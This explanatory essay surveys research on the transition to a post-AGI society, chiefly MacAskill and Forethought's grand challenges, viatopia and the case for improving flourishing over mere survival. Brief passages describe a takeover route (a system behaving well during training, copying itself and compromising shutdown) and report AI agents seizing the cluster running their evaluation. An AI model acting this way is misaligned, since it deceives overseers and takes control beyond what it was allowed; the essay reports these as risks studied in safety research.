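# Planning the transition to a post-AGI society: what it would mean for it to go well

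## What is a post-AGI society, and who is planning for it?

A post-AGI society is one that has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Researchers studying the transition to such a society try to work out which decisions people will face as these systems arrive, which will be hard to undo, and what anyone can usefully do about them beforehand. The field is small, and most of its literature dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it comes from Forethought, a research group whose members include the philosopher William MacAskill.

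Older work on the dangers of advanced AI is mostly about people losing control of the systems they build. Researchers now studying post-AGI society accept that this danger is real, but they focus on others. A society could keep full control of its AI and still become a dictatorship, or fight a war with weapons that nobody has invented yet.

### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which set out much of the agenda, uses a definition from earlier work on levels of AGI, in which the system must outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A society could therefore have AGI while people still do manual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Those who expect it soon after AGI usually expect an intelligence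 explosion, a period of very rapid growth in AI capability driven at least partly by AI doing AI research.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers train modern systems rather than programming their aims line by line. Because this training largely rewards behaviour that looks good to developers, a system can learn to look good without acquiring the intended aims. Human judgement also becomes a weaker check once AI systems do work that people cannot follow. In an AI takeover, systems with unwanted aims disempower humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch how this might happen. A capable system could behave well during training, copy itself after release and compromise the means of shutting it down, all before anyone discovers its aims.

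Estimates of the risk differ widely. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, just over half gave at least a 10% chance that loss of control over AI would lead to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a higher figure in three public lectures in November 2026, the text of which appears in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast as they could, and he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. These are expert judgements, and no one can measure the risk directly.

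The lectures also describe the state of AI in late 2026. AI has already automated mathematics, and Christiano expects it to start automating AI research too, with much faster progress within a year or two. In one incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano compares this to the early stages of a takeover attempt, with the important difference that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

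An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys nearly all the value the future could have had. Extinction is the usual example, but people could survive one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) mentions, as examples, a global totalitarian regime that never ends and a misaligned superintelligence that keeps the human species alive much as people conserve giant pandas.

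### The "all or nothing" view

Many people who expect superintelligence believe that alignment is the only problem that needs attention in advance. In their view, if developers fail at it, humanity will permanently lose control and no other preparation will have mattered. If they succeed, superintelligence will help people with all their remaining problems, and its help will be better than anything people could work out today.

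MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view. They cite essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, and by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. They add that research on AI governance has never been only about misalignment. They argue that the view leaves out many important decisions, some of which will come up, or become impossible to influence, before any aligned superintelligence exists to help.

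Many of these decisions, such as how to handle missile defence or who can own asteroids, have little to do with the design of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that most of the problems the Industrial Revolution created were likewise not about steam engines. AI makes these decisions urgent by speeding up the development of the technology behind them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human deliberation stays about as slow as it is now.

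The problems also interact, which is another reason to doubt that any one of them can represent the rest. Merging the world's AGI projects into one would ease the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power. Someone who cared only about AI takeover might support the merger without considering who would run it.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if it is hard to reverse and its handling strongly affects how good present and future lives are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* groups these challenges under ten headings. The first two are AI takeover and highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals. Power could become concentrated, for instance in a leader whose army and civil service consist of loyal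 AI systems. Lock-in could make values, institutions or a distribution of power almost impossible to change. Societies will have to decide how to treat AI agents and digital minds (beings that run on computers and may have interests that matter morally), and how to govern space and its resources. New competitive pressures may favour the most reckless company or country. AI could also improve or damage people's ability to reason, which the paper covers under "epistemic disruption". A society could fail to achieve abundance or to share it. The final heading, "unknown unknowns", might cover most of what happens.

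A footnote in the paper defines "grand challenge" exactly. Let *E* be the value of immediate, painless human extinction, and let *B* be the value of a civilisation in which everyone has perfect moral motivation and works together for the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.001 × (*B* − *E*).

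MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the threshold with a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. Suppose that value rises in proportion to resources, that the regime produces nothing of value, and that the future is otherwise on course for a tenth of the range between *E* and *B*. Losing that 1% for certain would then reduce the future's value by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the range, which just meets the threshold. In practice nobody can do this calculation for space law or digital rights, so the list rests on judgement, even though the threshold defines the term.

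The concept of a grand challenge is deliberately broader than existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk "that threatens the destruction of humanity’s longterm potential". Losing 1% of all resources may qualify as a grand challenge, even though it leaves that potential mostly intact. A world dictatorship that a revolution could overthrow, but probably won't, may also qualify. Humanity would keep its potential in Ord's sense but lose most of its expected value.

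### Expected value and longtermism

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving 100 lives for certain.

MacAskill and Assadi apply the idea to an imaginary choice about world government. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, creating a 1% risk of extinction over the century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving civilisation without the government is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it has a value of 95. Refusal is better, although it leaves a chance of extinction. The answer depends on these made-up figures. If the extinction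 risk were 6%, refusal would be worth 94 and the government would be the better choice.

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is one of the main moral priorities of the present. Strong longtermism holds that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. The usual argument is that if civilisation survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small improvement in their prospects has a very large expected value. MacAskill and Assadi note that people don't have to be utilitarians to reach this conclusion. Critics reply that nobody can foresee the effects of an action over thousands of years. They also distrust calculations in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit outweighs any ordinary good, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

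Much of the agenda does not depend on longtermism. A coup, an engineered pandemic or a collapse in wages would hurt people who are alive today if AGI arrives within their lifetimes. A person who values only the next few decades can apply the definition of a grand challenge to those decades alone. The treatment of digital minds could also become a near-term question if such minds exist soon and can suffer. Debates about who should settle distant star systems depend much more on longtermism, as does the argument that improving a civilisation that survives anyway could matter as much as saving it. Someone who rejects longtermism could therefore keep most of the agenda but would probably rank its items differently.

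### Origins of the research

The concept of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about it from 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that utilitarians of a certain kind should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. He later extended this advice, as a rule of thumb, to anyone acting out of impartial concern, saying they should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to general readers.

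Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did much the same for AI takeover. MacAskill took part in the seminars for that book in 2012 and 2013 and said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that they frustrated him because he expected such speculative work to have little effect. He now thinks he was wrong, and the book's influence is one of his reasons for starting early on other problems. His *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argued that people can help the distant future by improving its values as well as by preventing extinction.

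Lukas Finnveden's *Project Ideas* (2024) outlined the present agenda before Forethought existed in its current form. Finnveden observed that people worried about rapid AI progress usually mentioned misalignment and bioweapons, and he turned to problems that would remain even without those two. These included coups by people who control obedient AI systems, voting rights in a world where new persons are as easy to copy as software, and threats between states that can use AI to make binding commitments. He also suggested possible norms to discuss, including a ban on any country starting an intelligence explosion on its own, unless another had already done so or most other nations agreed, and a cap on technological and economic growth at perhaps five times its 2023 level. Finnveden also wanted someone to describe a great outcome in detail, reasoning that people who can see what cooperation would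 bring are less likely to race.

Forethought began in mid-2024, partly out of an older foundation of the same name, and launched publicly in March 2025. Its founders are Max Dalton, MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. In its launch post, Forethought named the Future of Humanity Institute as an inspiration and described two lines of research, one on preparing for an intelligence explosion and the other on reaching a near-best future. The second includes designing a "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for such a future. The founders planned to keep the group small and to write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government.

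MacAskill calls the field "AGI preparedness", and he described to 80,000 Hours two ways of finding neglected problems in it. A researcher can start from AI that matches people at some crucial task and model the changes over the following decade, or start from a good post-AGI society and work backwards to what could prevent it. The second method is difficult because, as MacAskill admits, he has "no clue what that good society looks like".

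### Who else is asking

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without an AI takeover, as governments, economies and cultures come to need them less. Duvenaud, Douglas and others have also organised workshops on post-AGI society, where researchers ask whether any stable arrangement between people and much more capable AI would be good for people. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that the transition has gone well and asks what would give life meaning once machines can do everything better.

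The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has written the most complete plan. Its "Plan A", described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), sets out year by year, up to 2040, what would happen if the United States made only good choices while other countries behaved as they normally would. The plan depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly. It is meant to set a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to a better outcome.

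The companies that build the most capable systems have published far less about the future they hope for. In *Being Against Handoverism*, a commentary from December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses most of them of having no plan. In his account, company leaders know that the public does not want AI to take charge, but they have not found a workable alternative. Mowshowitz is not a neutral judge, since he would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. He also reports a more specific position from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, but concedes that he does not know how to impose the speed limit this would require.

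Forethought's research has expanded well beyond its first paper. By November 2026, its *Our research* page listed 82 pieces, on subjects as different as the mathematics of intelligence explosions and the economics of data centres in orbit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (Forethought, March 2026) lists eight projects, roughly in order of preference: independent evaluation of AI character, automated research on big strategic questions, security checks for sabotage and hidden loyalties, deals with possibly misaligned AI systems, AI tools for collective reasoning, AI tools for coordination, a space governance institute, and a coalition of AI researchers prepared to act together if developers cross basic red lines. Some of their colleagues disagree with parts of the selection and order.

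## What would count as the transition going well?

MacAskill admitted in 2025 that he could not say what a good post-AGI society looks like. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he still doesn't describe one, but he proposes "viatopia" ("by way of this place"), a society that would be able to find out what a good society looks like. Such a society is heading for a near-best future, meaning one at least 90% as good as the best feasible future, even if its members cannot yet describe it. MacAskill compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but know they would see more from higher ground.

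### Utopianism and protopianism

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. The first is utopianism, which means working out what an ideal society would be and aiming for it. He objects that utopians have always been wrong. Writers since Plato have described perfect societies that look dystopian to later readers, and he expects our own attempts to look just as bad to our descendants.

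Population ethics, the field of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, is a current example. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that every well-specified theory in the field implies that, with fixed resources, the best future consists of copies of whichever life uses them to produce the most wellbeing. He finds this hard to believe, and his own "saturation view" gives each further copy less value than the one before. If utopians had already built an older theory into the AI systems running the world, his correction would have come too late.

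Protopianism is the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for what the philosopher Karl Popper had earlier called "piecemeal engineering". Protopians solve the most urgent problems one by one, without an overall picture of where society should go. MacAskill likens this to a hill-climbing algorithm, which takes any small step upwards and never goes down, even to reach a higher peak. He thinks the method has a lot of merit, but the arrival of superintelligence would create many huge problems at once, and protopians would need a way to rank them.

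### When cures conflict with safety

Faster AI progress could bring cures for diseases sooner, while slower progress would leave more time to make AI safe. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the three approaches lead to different choices here. A utopian might give an AI system the correct moral theory, classical utilitarianism for instance, and hand it control. A protopian sees people dying now and may want the cures as quickly as possible. Someone aiming for viatopia would accept a delay in the cures if it made a permanently bad future less likely.

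The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that an AI system that might soon kill everyone is also an urgent problem, so a protopian could favour caution too. MacAskill replied that this risk is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism gives no grounds for treating one problem as far more important than another. The second claim seems too strong. Governments and charities often rank problems by the number of lives at stake, and they don't need a theory of the ideal society to do so.

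Counting lives can also favour speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead*, calling accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does not fully endorse the paper's moral premise, which he described in an online discussion of the paper as a possible component of a more complex view.

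The advice therefore depends heavily on whose lives count. Ten years without new cures would be a serious loss for people alive today, many of whom would die waiting. But ten years is very little compared with the whole future of civilisation, and even a small reduction in the risk of permanent catastrophe could justify the delay. MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia is based on the second perspective.

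### The formal definition

In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An "outcome" is the whole history of a society, including how it reached its final state. Someone could therefore judge a future to be less than near-best because a dictator, even a benevolent one, seized power to bring it about.

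Suppose that the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Four imaginary societies would score as follows.

| What the society can expect | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of a future worth 95, otherwise extinction | 57 | Yes |
| A future worth 30, for certain | 30 | No |
| A future worth 55, for certain | 55 | Yes |
| 60% chance of 95, 20% chance of extinction, 20% chance of a future worth −100 | 37 | No |

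The society in the top row qualifies despite a 40% chance of extinction. This is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might have, which includes very low catastrophic risk. The formal definition doesn't require low risk, although low risk raises a society's score. If this society cut its risk of extinction to 5%, its score would rise to about 90, but it already qualifies. The society with a certain future worth 55 is another awkward case, because it qualifies with no chance of a near-best future.

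MacAskill offers another version for people who doubt that value can be measured on a numerical scale: a viatopia has a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. All four societies in the table fail this test. This version is less precise but closer to what "on track for a near-best future" seems to mean.

### What a viatopia would contain

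Nobody can calculate such scores for a real society, so in practice the idea depends on a list of things that would put a society in a good position. MacAskill starts from the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who coined the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. Rawls used primary goods to compare how well off people are without first deciding which way of life is best.

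MacAskill applies the same idea to whole societies. "Societal primary goods" would benefit a society whatever future its members want. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. It also includes the ability to coordinate, so that societies can avoid wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off. A religious commonwealth and a society devoted to pleasure could both use all of these. The goods can conflict, though. More advanced biology lets a society cure more diseases but also make worse pathogens, and the list includes no way to decide how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

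A rich and safe society could still go in a bad direction, so MacAskill adds conditions that would help it choose a better one. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and its people should be willing and able to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time in its public debates. Its decision-making should help people achieve what they value as fully as possible. Finally, these arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

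MacAskill argued on 80,000 Hours that stability need not conflict with keeping options open, and gave the convention that wrote the United States constitution as an example. The delegates fixed a set of procedures that allowed experiment, free debate and later amendment. They could instead have given absolute power to one family, which would also have been stable but would have left far less room to develop.

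David Mathers, commenting on MacAskill's essay, noticed that it did not mention concentration of power or wealth, which a society on its way to a good future would presumably want to avoid. In the interview, MacAskill strongly favoured spreading power widely. He argued that any single ruler probably has mistaken moral views and is less likely to correct them without equals to argue with. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that when fewer people hold power, fewer value systems are likely to influence the future.

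William MacAskill promised in the essay that later ones would describe viatopia more concretely. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists his articles up to April 2026. None of the later ones has viatopia in its title, although some deal with parts of the subject, such as a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. In the interview, he instead listed the questions that a full account would have to answer. How widely should power be spread, and should AI systems or future generations have any of it? Which major decisions should people make early, and which should they postpone? Should they decide by voting, through markets or in some other way? He said his views on these questions kept changing.

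### The long reflection

Viatopia is a broader version of the "long reflection", an idea that MacAskill and Toby Ord had promoted earlier. In the long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a stable period working out what a good future would be, before making irreversible choices. This is one possible viatopia, but a society could also be on track for a near-best future without holding one great debate.

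Estimates of how long the reflection would last have fallen. In 2018 MacAskill suggested that 10 billion people might debate for 10,000 years, and on another podcast he mentioned a million years. By 2026 he thought that help from superintelligent AI might make the reflection quite short. Stefan Torges questions this change in *How long is the long reflection?*, published in November 2026 in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter.

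Torges divides reflection into learning, which means acquiring more accurate beliefs, and becoming, which means changing what one values. AI can speed up learning enormously. But suppose an AI system simulates a person thinking for centuries and reports that the person would end up wanting to fill the world with a particular crystalline structure. The person still doesn't want that now, because hearing the result of the reflection doesn't change their values the way living through it would have. They could tell the AI to act on the simulated person's values anyway, but that would give control of the future to someone whose values may seem alien to them.

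Torges concludes that people can finish the reflection in months only by handing almost all of it to AI. He allows an exception if moral facts exist and understanding them is enough to make a person act on them, because people would then only need to learn those facts. Few people would want the future to rely on both being true. How long the reflection takes would therefore depend partly on how far people choose to defer to AI, and not only on how fast the AI is.

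No government is likely to commit to decades of debate, let alone thousands of years. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests starting with something much smaller. The country leading in AI could pause frontier development for one month, perhaps without losing its lead. Its leaders could then extend the pause if they needed more time, and they would have better information and better AI advice than anyone has today. Similarly, a one-month global constitutional convention could write a temporary constitution that lasts for a year and is then renegotiated.

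Readers raised two difficulties with this. OscarD expected people who favour rapid AI progress to see a renewable pause as a slippery slope, which would make it harder to win support for even a short one. Jacob Watts observed that a world sliding gradually into lock-in could also have a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before. MacAskill recognises this danger in the same essay, describing how a government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty. Whether short extensions lead to more reflection or more entrenchment would depend on who can grant them.

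### Nozick's framework and Drexler's Paretopia

In Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), communities pursue different visions of the good life, people are free to leave them, and no community may impose its vision on another. People therefore don't have to agree on a destination. MacAskill treats the meta-utopia as a possible viatopia and compares it with the "morally exploratory world" in his *What We Owe the Future*, where the best societies should win out over time because people freely choose them. A commenter called Simon suggested an evolutionary version, in which societies vary and change, and some mechanism ensures that those with higher welfare spread. That mechanism would be hard to design, because a community may grow by recruiting well or discouraging members from leaving, even if life in it is not especially good.

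The engineer Eric Drexler approaches the problem through incentives. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, he asked what would happen to conflict if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He looks for futures in which almost everyone gains, and calls this goal "Paretopia" after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

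A 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compares a modest increase in resources with an enormous one. Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources, and each country's utility rises with the logarithm of its resources, so every doubling adds the same amount of utility.

- If total resources grow by 50%, a country that keeps its half gains ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 units of utility. Seizing 90% of the new total would give it ln 2.7 ≈ 0.99, more than twice as much.
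- If total resources grow a thousandfold, keeping half brings a gain of ln 1000 ≈ 6.91, and seizing 90% brings ln 1800 ≈ 7.50, which is only about 9% more.

Suppose also that a country whose attempt fails is left with what it had at the start. With 50% growth, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of failure exceeds about 59%. With thousandfold growth, that threshold drops to 8%.

The extra utility from seizing 90% is the same in both cases, about 0.59. Drexler acknowledges this feature of a logarithmic model but argues that it misses something about how people see large gains in advance. Someone with $100,000 a year would be more excited by doubling it than by the difference between $100 million and $200 million. The argument is much weaker for anyone whose goals don't have diminishing returns. A group that wants to create as many happy lives as possible would always find 90% of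 the resources 1.8 times as valuable as half of them.

Drexler also recognises that people care about status and power over others, which growth cannot provide for everyone. The countries would also need to be safe from each other even if one became far richer. He believes this is possible but says it needs more investigation. If he is wrong, a country might try to seize the larger share just to protect itself.

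### Pictures of life afterwards

Some writers describe what life in a good post-AGI society might be like. Bostrom does this in *Deep Utopia* and in "Letter from Utopia", which tries to convey how good life could become. Such works can give people reasons to want a post-AGI society, but they were not meant as instructions for reaching one.

The leaders of AI companies mostly describe particular benefits. MacAskill regards *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as the longest account of this kind, and he also cites essays by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Company leaders have promised cures for diseases, better mental health, excellent education and great prosperity. MacAskill does not dispute that these would be good, but he argues that AGI would transform society, so a world like today's with more money and better health is not a realistic picture of what follows.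 A list of benefits also doesn't specify who would hold power or how people would settle their disagreements.

### Would competitive markets be enough?

MacAskill warns that without a positive vision, society may get whatever markets and geopolitics produce. Simon replies that markets might be the best route to viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone having to design it. He bases this on the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which he takes to show that markets without failures maximise social welfare. Governments would need to prevent any one superintelligence from dominating the market, and to tax activities that harm third parties.

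Toby Ord answered that the theorems do not show this. Under the first theorem, a competitive market without failures reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Such an outcome can still be terrible. If one person owns 99 of 100 loaves and another owns one, and both want more bread, the division is efficient because giving the poorer person a loaf means taking it from the richer one. Ord's example was a world that is wonderful for one person and miserable for 8 billion. He was unsure whether a market could produce that from today's starting point, since people don't usually agree to trades that make them worse off. But billions of people could certainly remain as poor as they are now.

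The second theorem is that, under further assumptions, a market can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one for society, after a suitable transfer of wealth. The transfer might have to be radical, and Ord thinks it is often the main reason the outcome is good.

Simon agreed that redistribution was essential and restated the proposal: competitive markets, corrections for market failure, and taxes and transfers might be enough, and existing institutions might be able to manage all three as economies grow. This is a reasonable starting point and easier to picture than most alternatives, but it leaves a political problem. People must first decide how much wealth to transfer and which beings are entitled to own any, and neither theorem answers these questions. The theorems also take people's preferences as given, so a market could be efficient even if it satisfied preferences based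 on mistaken values.

### Are waystations easier to judge than destinations?

Mathers put the most basic objection to MacAskill, which is that people who are bad at describing a utopia may be no better at describing a viatopia. If they are equally bad at both, asking about viatopia instead doesn't help.

MacAskill's essay suggests an answer by comparing society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can still know that a good education will help. This reasoning works when many different goals require the same preparation, and it is fairly convincing for the societal primary goods. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that a nuclear war would be bad for their plans, and there is plenty of historical evidence of what wars do.

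It is less convincing for the steering conditions. To check that better arguments are winning, someone has to know which arguments are better, and Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about that. The formal definition has the same weakness, because nobody can estimate a society's expected value without some view of how good its possible futures would be. Viatopia therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the need for knowledge about the ideal future.

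A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that "we" could agree on even this much, and called hoping for consensus a kind of utopianism. Another reader wondered whether society should ever settle on a destination, or should remain a viatopia "all the way down", always open to changing course. MacAskill's definition would allow this if a society that never settles can still be near-best. Tristan Katz worried that an attractive vision could distract people from the case for delaying AI.

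Simon also asked when viatopian and protopian advice would differ, since protopians already want prosperity and less risk of war. For many policies, it probably wouldn't. Charbel Raphael would combine the approaches, with local experiments in good societies, a budget for the most pressing problems, and viatopia as a shared ideal. The difference is clearest for decisions that harm nobody at the time. For example, a treaty that permanently divided distant star systems among today's governments might solve an urgent dispute and leave every living person satisfied. A protopian would have little reason to object, but someone aiming for viatopia would want the treaty to expire so that later generations could reconsider it.

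## Is it enough to avoid catastrophe?

A civilisation could follow Bostrom's rule of thumb, avoid every existential catastrophe, and still end up with a small fraction of the value it might have had. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important as making sure it survives. He wrote two of the series' essays with Moorhouse, and a technical supplement with the economist Philip Trammell.

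### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" (*S*) is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. "Flourishing" (*F*) is the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0% and the best feasible future is 100%.

Failed futures have almost no value, so the expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) treats the risk of extinction after 2100 as fixed. That risk would reduce the benefit of work on either factor by the same proportion, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

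In MacAskill's main example, which is close to his own view, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising *F* by only 2.5 points, to 12.5%, would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

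| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from solving Surviving | Gain from solving Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The ratio equals the odds of surviving, *S*/(1 − *S*), divided by the corresponding figure for flourishing, *F*/(1 − *F*). Flourishing is therefore the larger problem whenever *F* is lower than *S*. MacAskill concedes in his launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. He cites estimates of about 4% for extinction this century from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters, and 16% from Ord for all existential risks. One commenter replied that people who study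 AI alignment full-time are much more pessimistic. If *S* were 50%, as Christiano's coin flip would suggest for a world that builds AI as fast as it can, the ratio would fall from 36 to 9. It would reach 1 only if *S* were 10%.

Forecasters have at least tried to estimate *S*, but nobody has comparable evidence about *F*, and the ratio is very sensitive to *F*. With *S* fixed at 80%, lowering *F* from 50% to 1% raises the ratio from 4 to 396.

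### Why only "in the same ballpark"?

These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. To decide what to work on, people also need to know how much others are already doing and how much progress extra work would bring. MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of low flourishing is about 100 times larger than the problem of not surviving, and 10 to 100 times more neglected. They also guess that it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, meaning that the same effort solves a smaller share of it.

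Multiplied together, these guesses favour work on flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. MacAskill claims much less, because he is least sure about tractability. He calls tractability the strongest argument against his position and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing should come first.

The case for neglectedness starts from people's desire to stay alive. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. If the danger became obvious, some of this demand would turn into action. There is no similar demand for preventing subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now.

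But that also makes progress on flourishing harder. Warning people about a danger they already fear is easier than persuading them to care about something new. A single company can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rights for AI systems and rules for distant space would need laws and often international agreements. New fields also take years to develop, and the supplement acknowledges that work on flourishing looks better if AGI is at least three years away. More recently, Christiano expects much faster AI progress within a year or two, which makes the lack of time a more serious problem than it was in 2025.

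MacAskill and Trammell are encouraged by the history of AI safety, which they themselves once thought intractable. Researchers made progress by working on small versions of the problem in existing systems and by founding organisations that could train and employ others. Rules for asteroid mining might similarly be a small version of the rules for other star systems. AI safety is a real precedent, but it is one of the successes, and a fair comparison would include fields that received early attention and made no progress.

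The supplement also argues that saving the world from catastrophe may be less valuable than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably in bad shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

- If it is well run, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%.
- If it is badly run, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%.

On average, *F* is 10% and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the probability that the world was badly run is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) = 95%. The expected *F* of the rescued world is then only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

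A commenter on the launch post objected that competition between companies and countries increases the risk from AI but has also produced much of human progress, so a dangerous world might have an unusually good future. MacAskill replied that competition may not bring the same benefits after AGI, and that in a well-run world someone would probably have reduced the risk already. Both arguments depend on what causes the danger. The figures in the example are invented.

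### Common-sense utopia

The case for flourishing depends on *F* being low. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many surviving futures would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best feasible one, if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They compare reaching a mostly great future to sailing to an island. The essay considers how big the island is, which represents how common such futures are, and leaves aside whether the crew would steer towards it.

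Moorhouse and MacAskill write that since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments or rigid hierarchies. Many, including some victims, did not see these practices as wrong. They argue that the present is a moral catastrophe too, and that people with very different values should agree. Opponents of abortion can point to over 70 million abortions a year. People who give equal weight to everyone in the world can point to the millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. Farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery each year, which may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

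Greater wealth and better technology might solve these problems without anyone aiming for an ideal society. To test this idea, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, science advances safely, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

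Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future could have lost most of the value available. Most people would still be delighted with it, and an "easygoing liberal", who wants people to be able to live as they choose, would consider it at least mostly great.

### How one mistake could lose most of the value

The common-sense utopia may be too small. If a galaxy full of good lives is worth billions of times as much as a solar system full of them, a civilisation that stays near the Sun misses almost all the value it could have achieved. Its inhabitants might never notice, since they would not be better off if more people existed elsewhere.

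A larger civilisation could also choose the wrong kind of population. Suppose the same resources could support either a million people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better. A critical-level view instead adds up how far each person's wellbeing is above or below some threshold. With a threshold of 5, the smaller population scores 95 million and the larger one scores minus 4 billion. A society that chose confidently between them could make a terrible mistake even if nobody broke a promise or was injured.

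Digital beings could greatly outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they own software today, the digital beings may have much worse lives than they could have had, even if they don't suffer. But if they can all vote, they could soon control society, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks specifically human values matter most.

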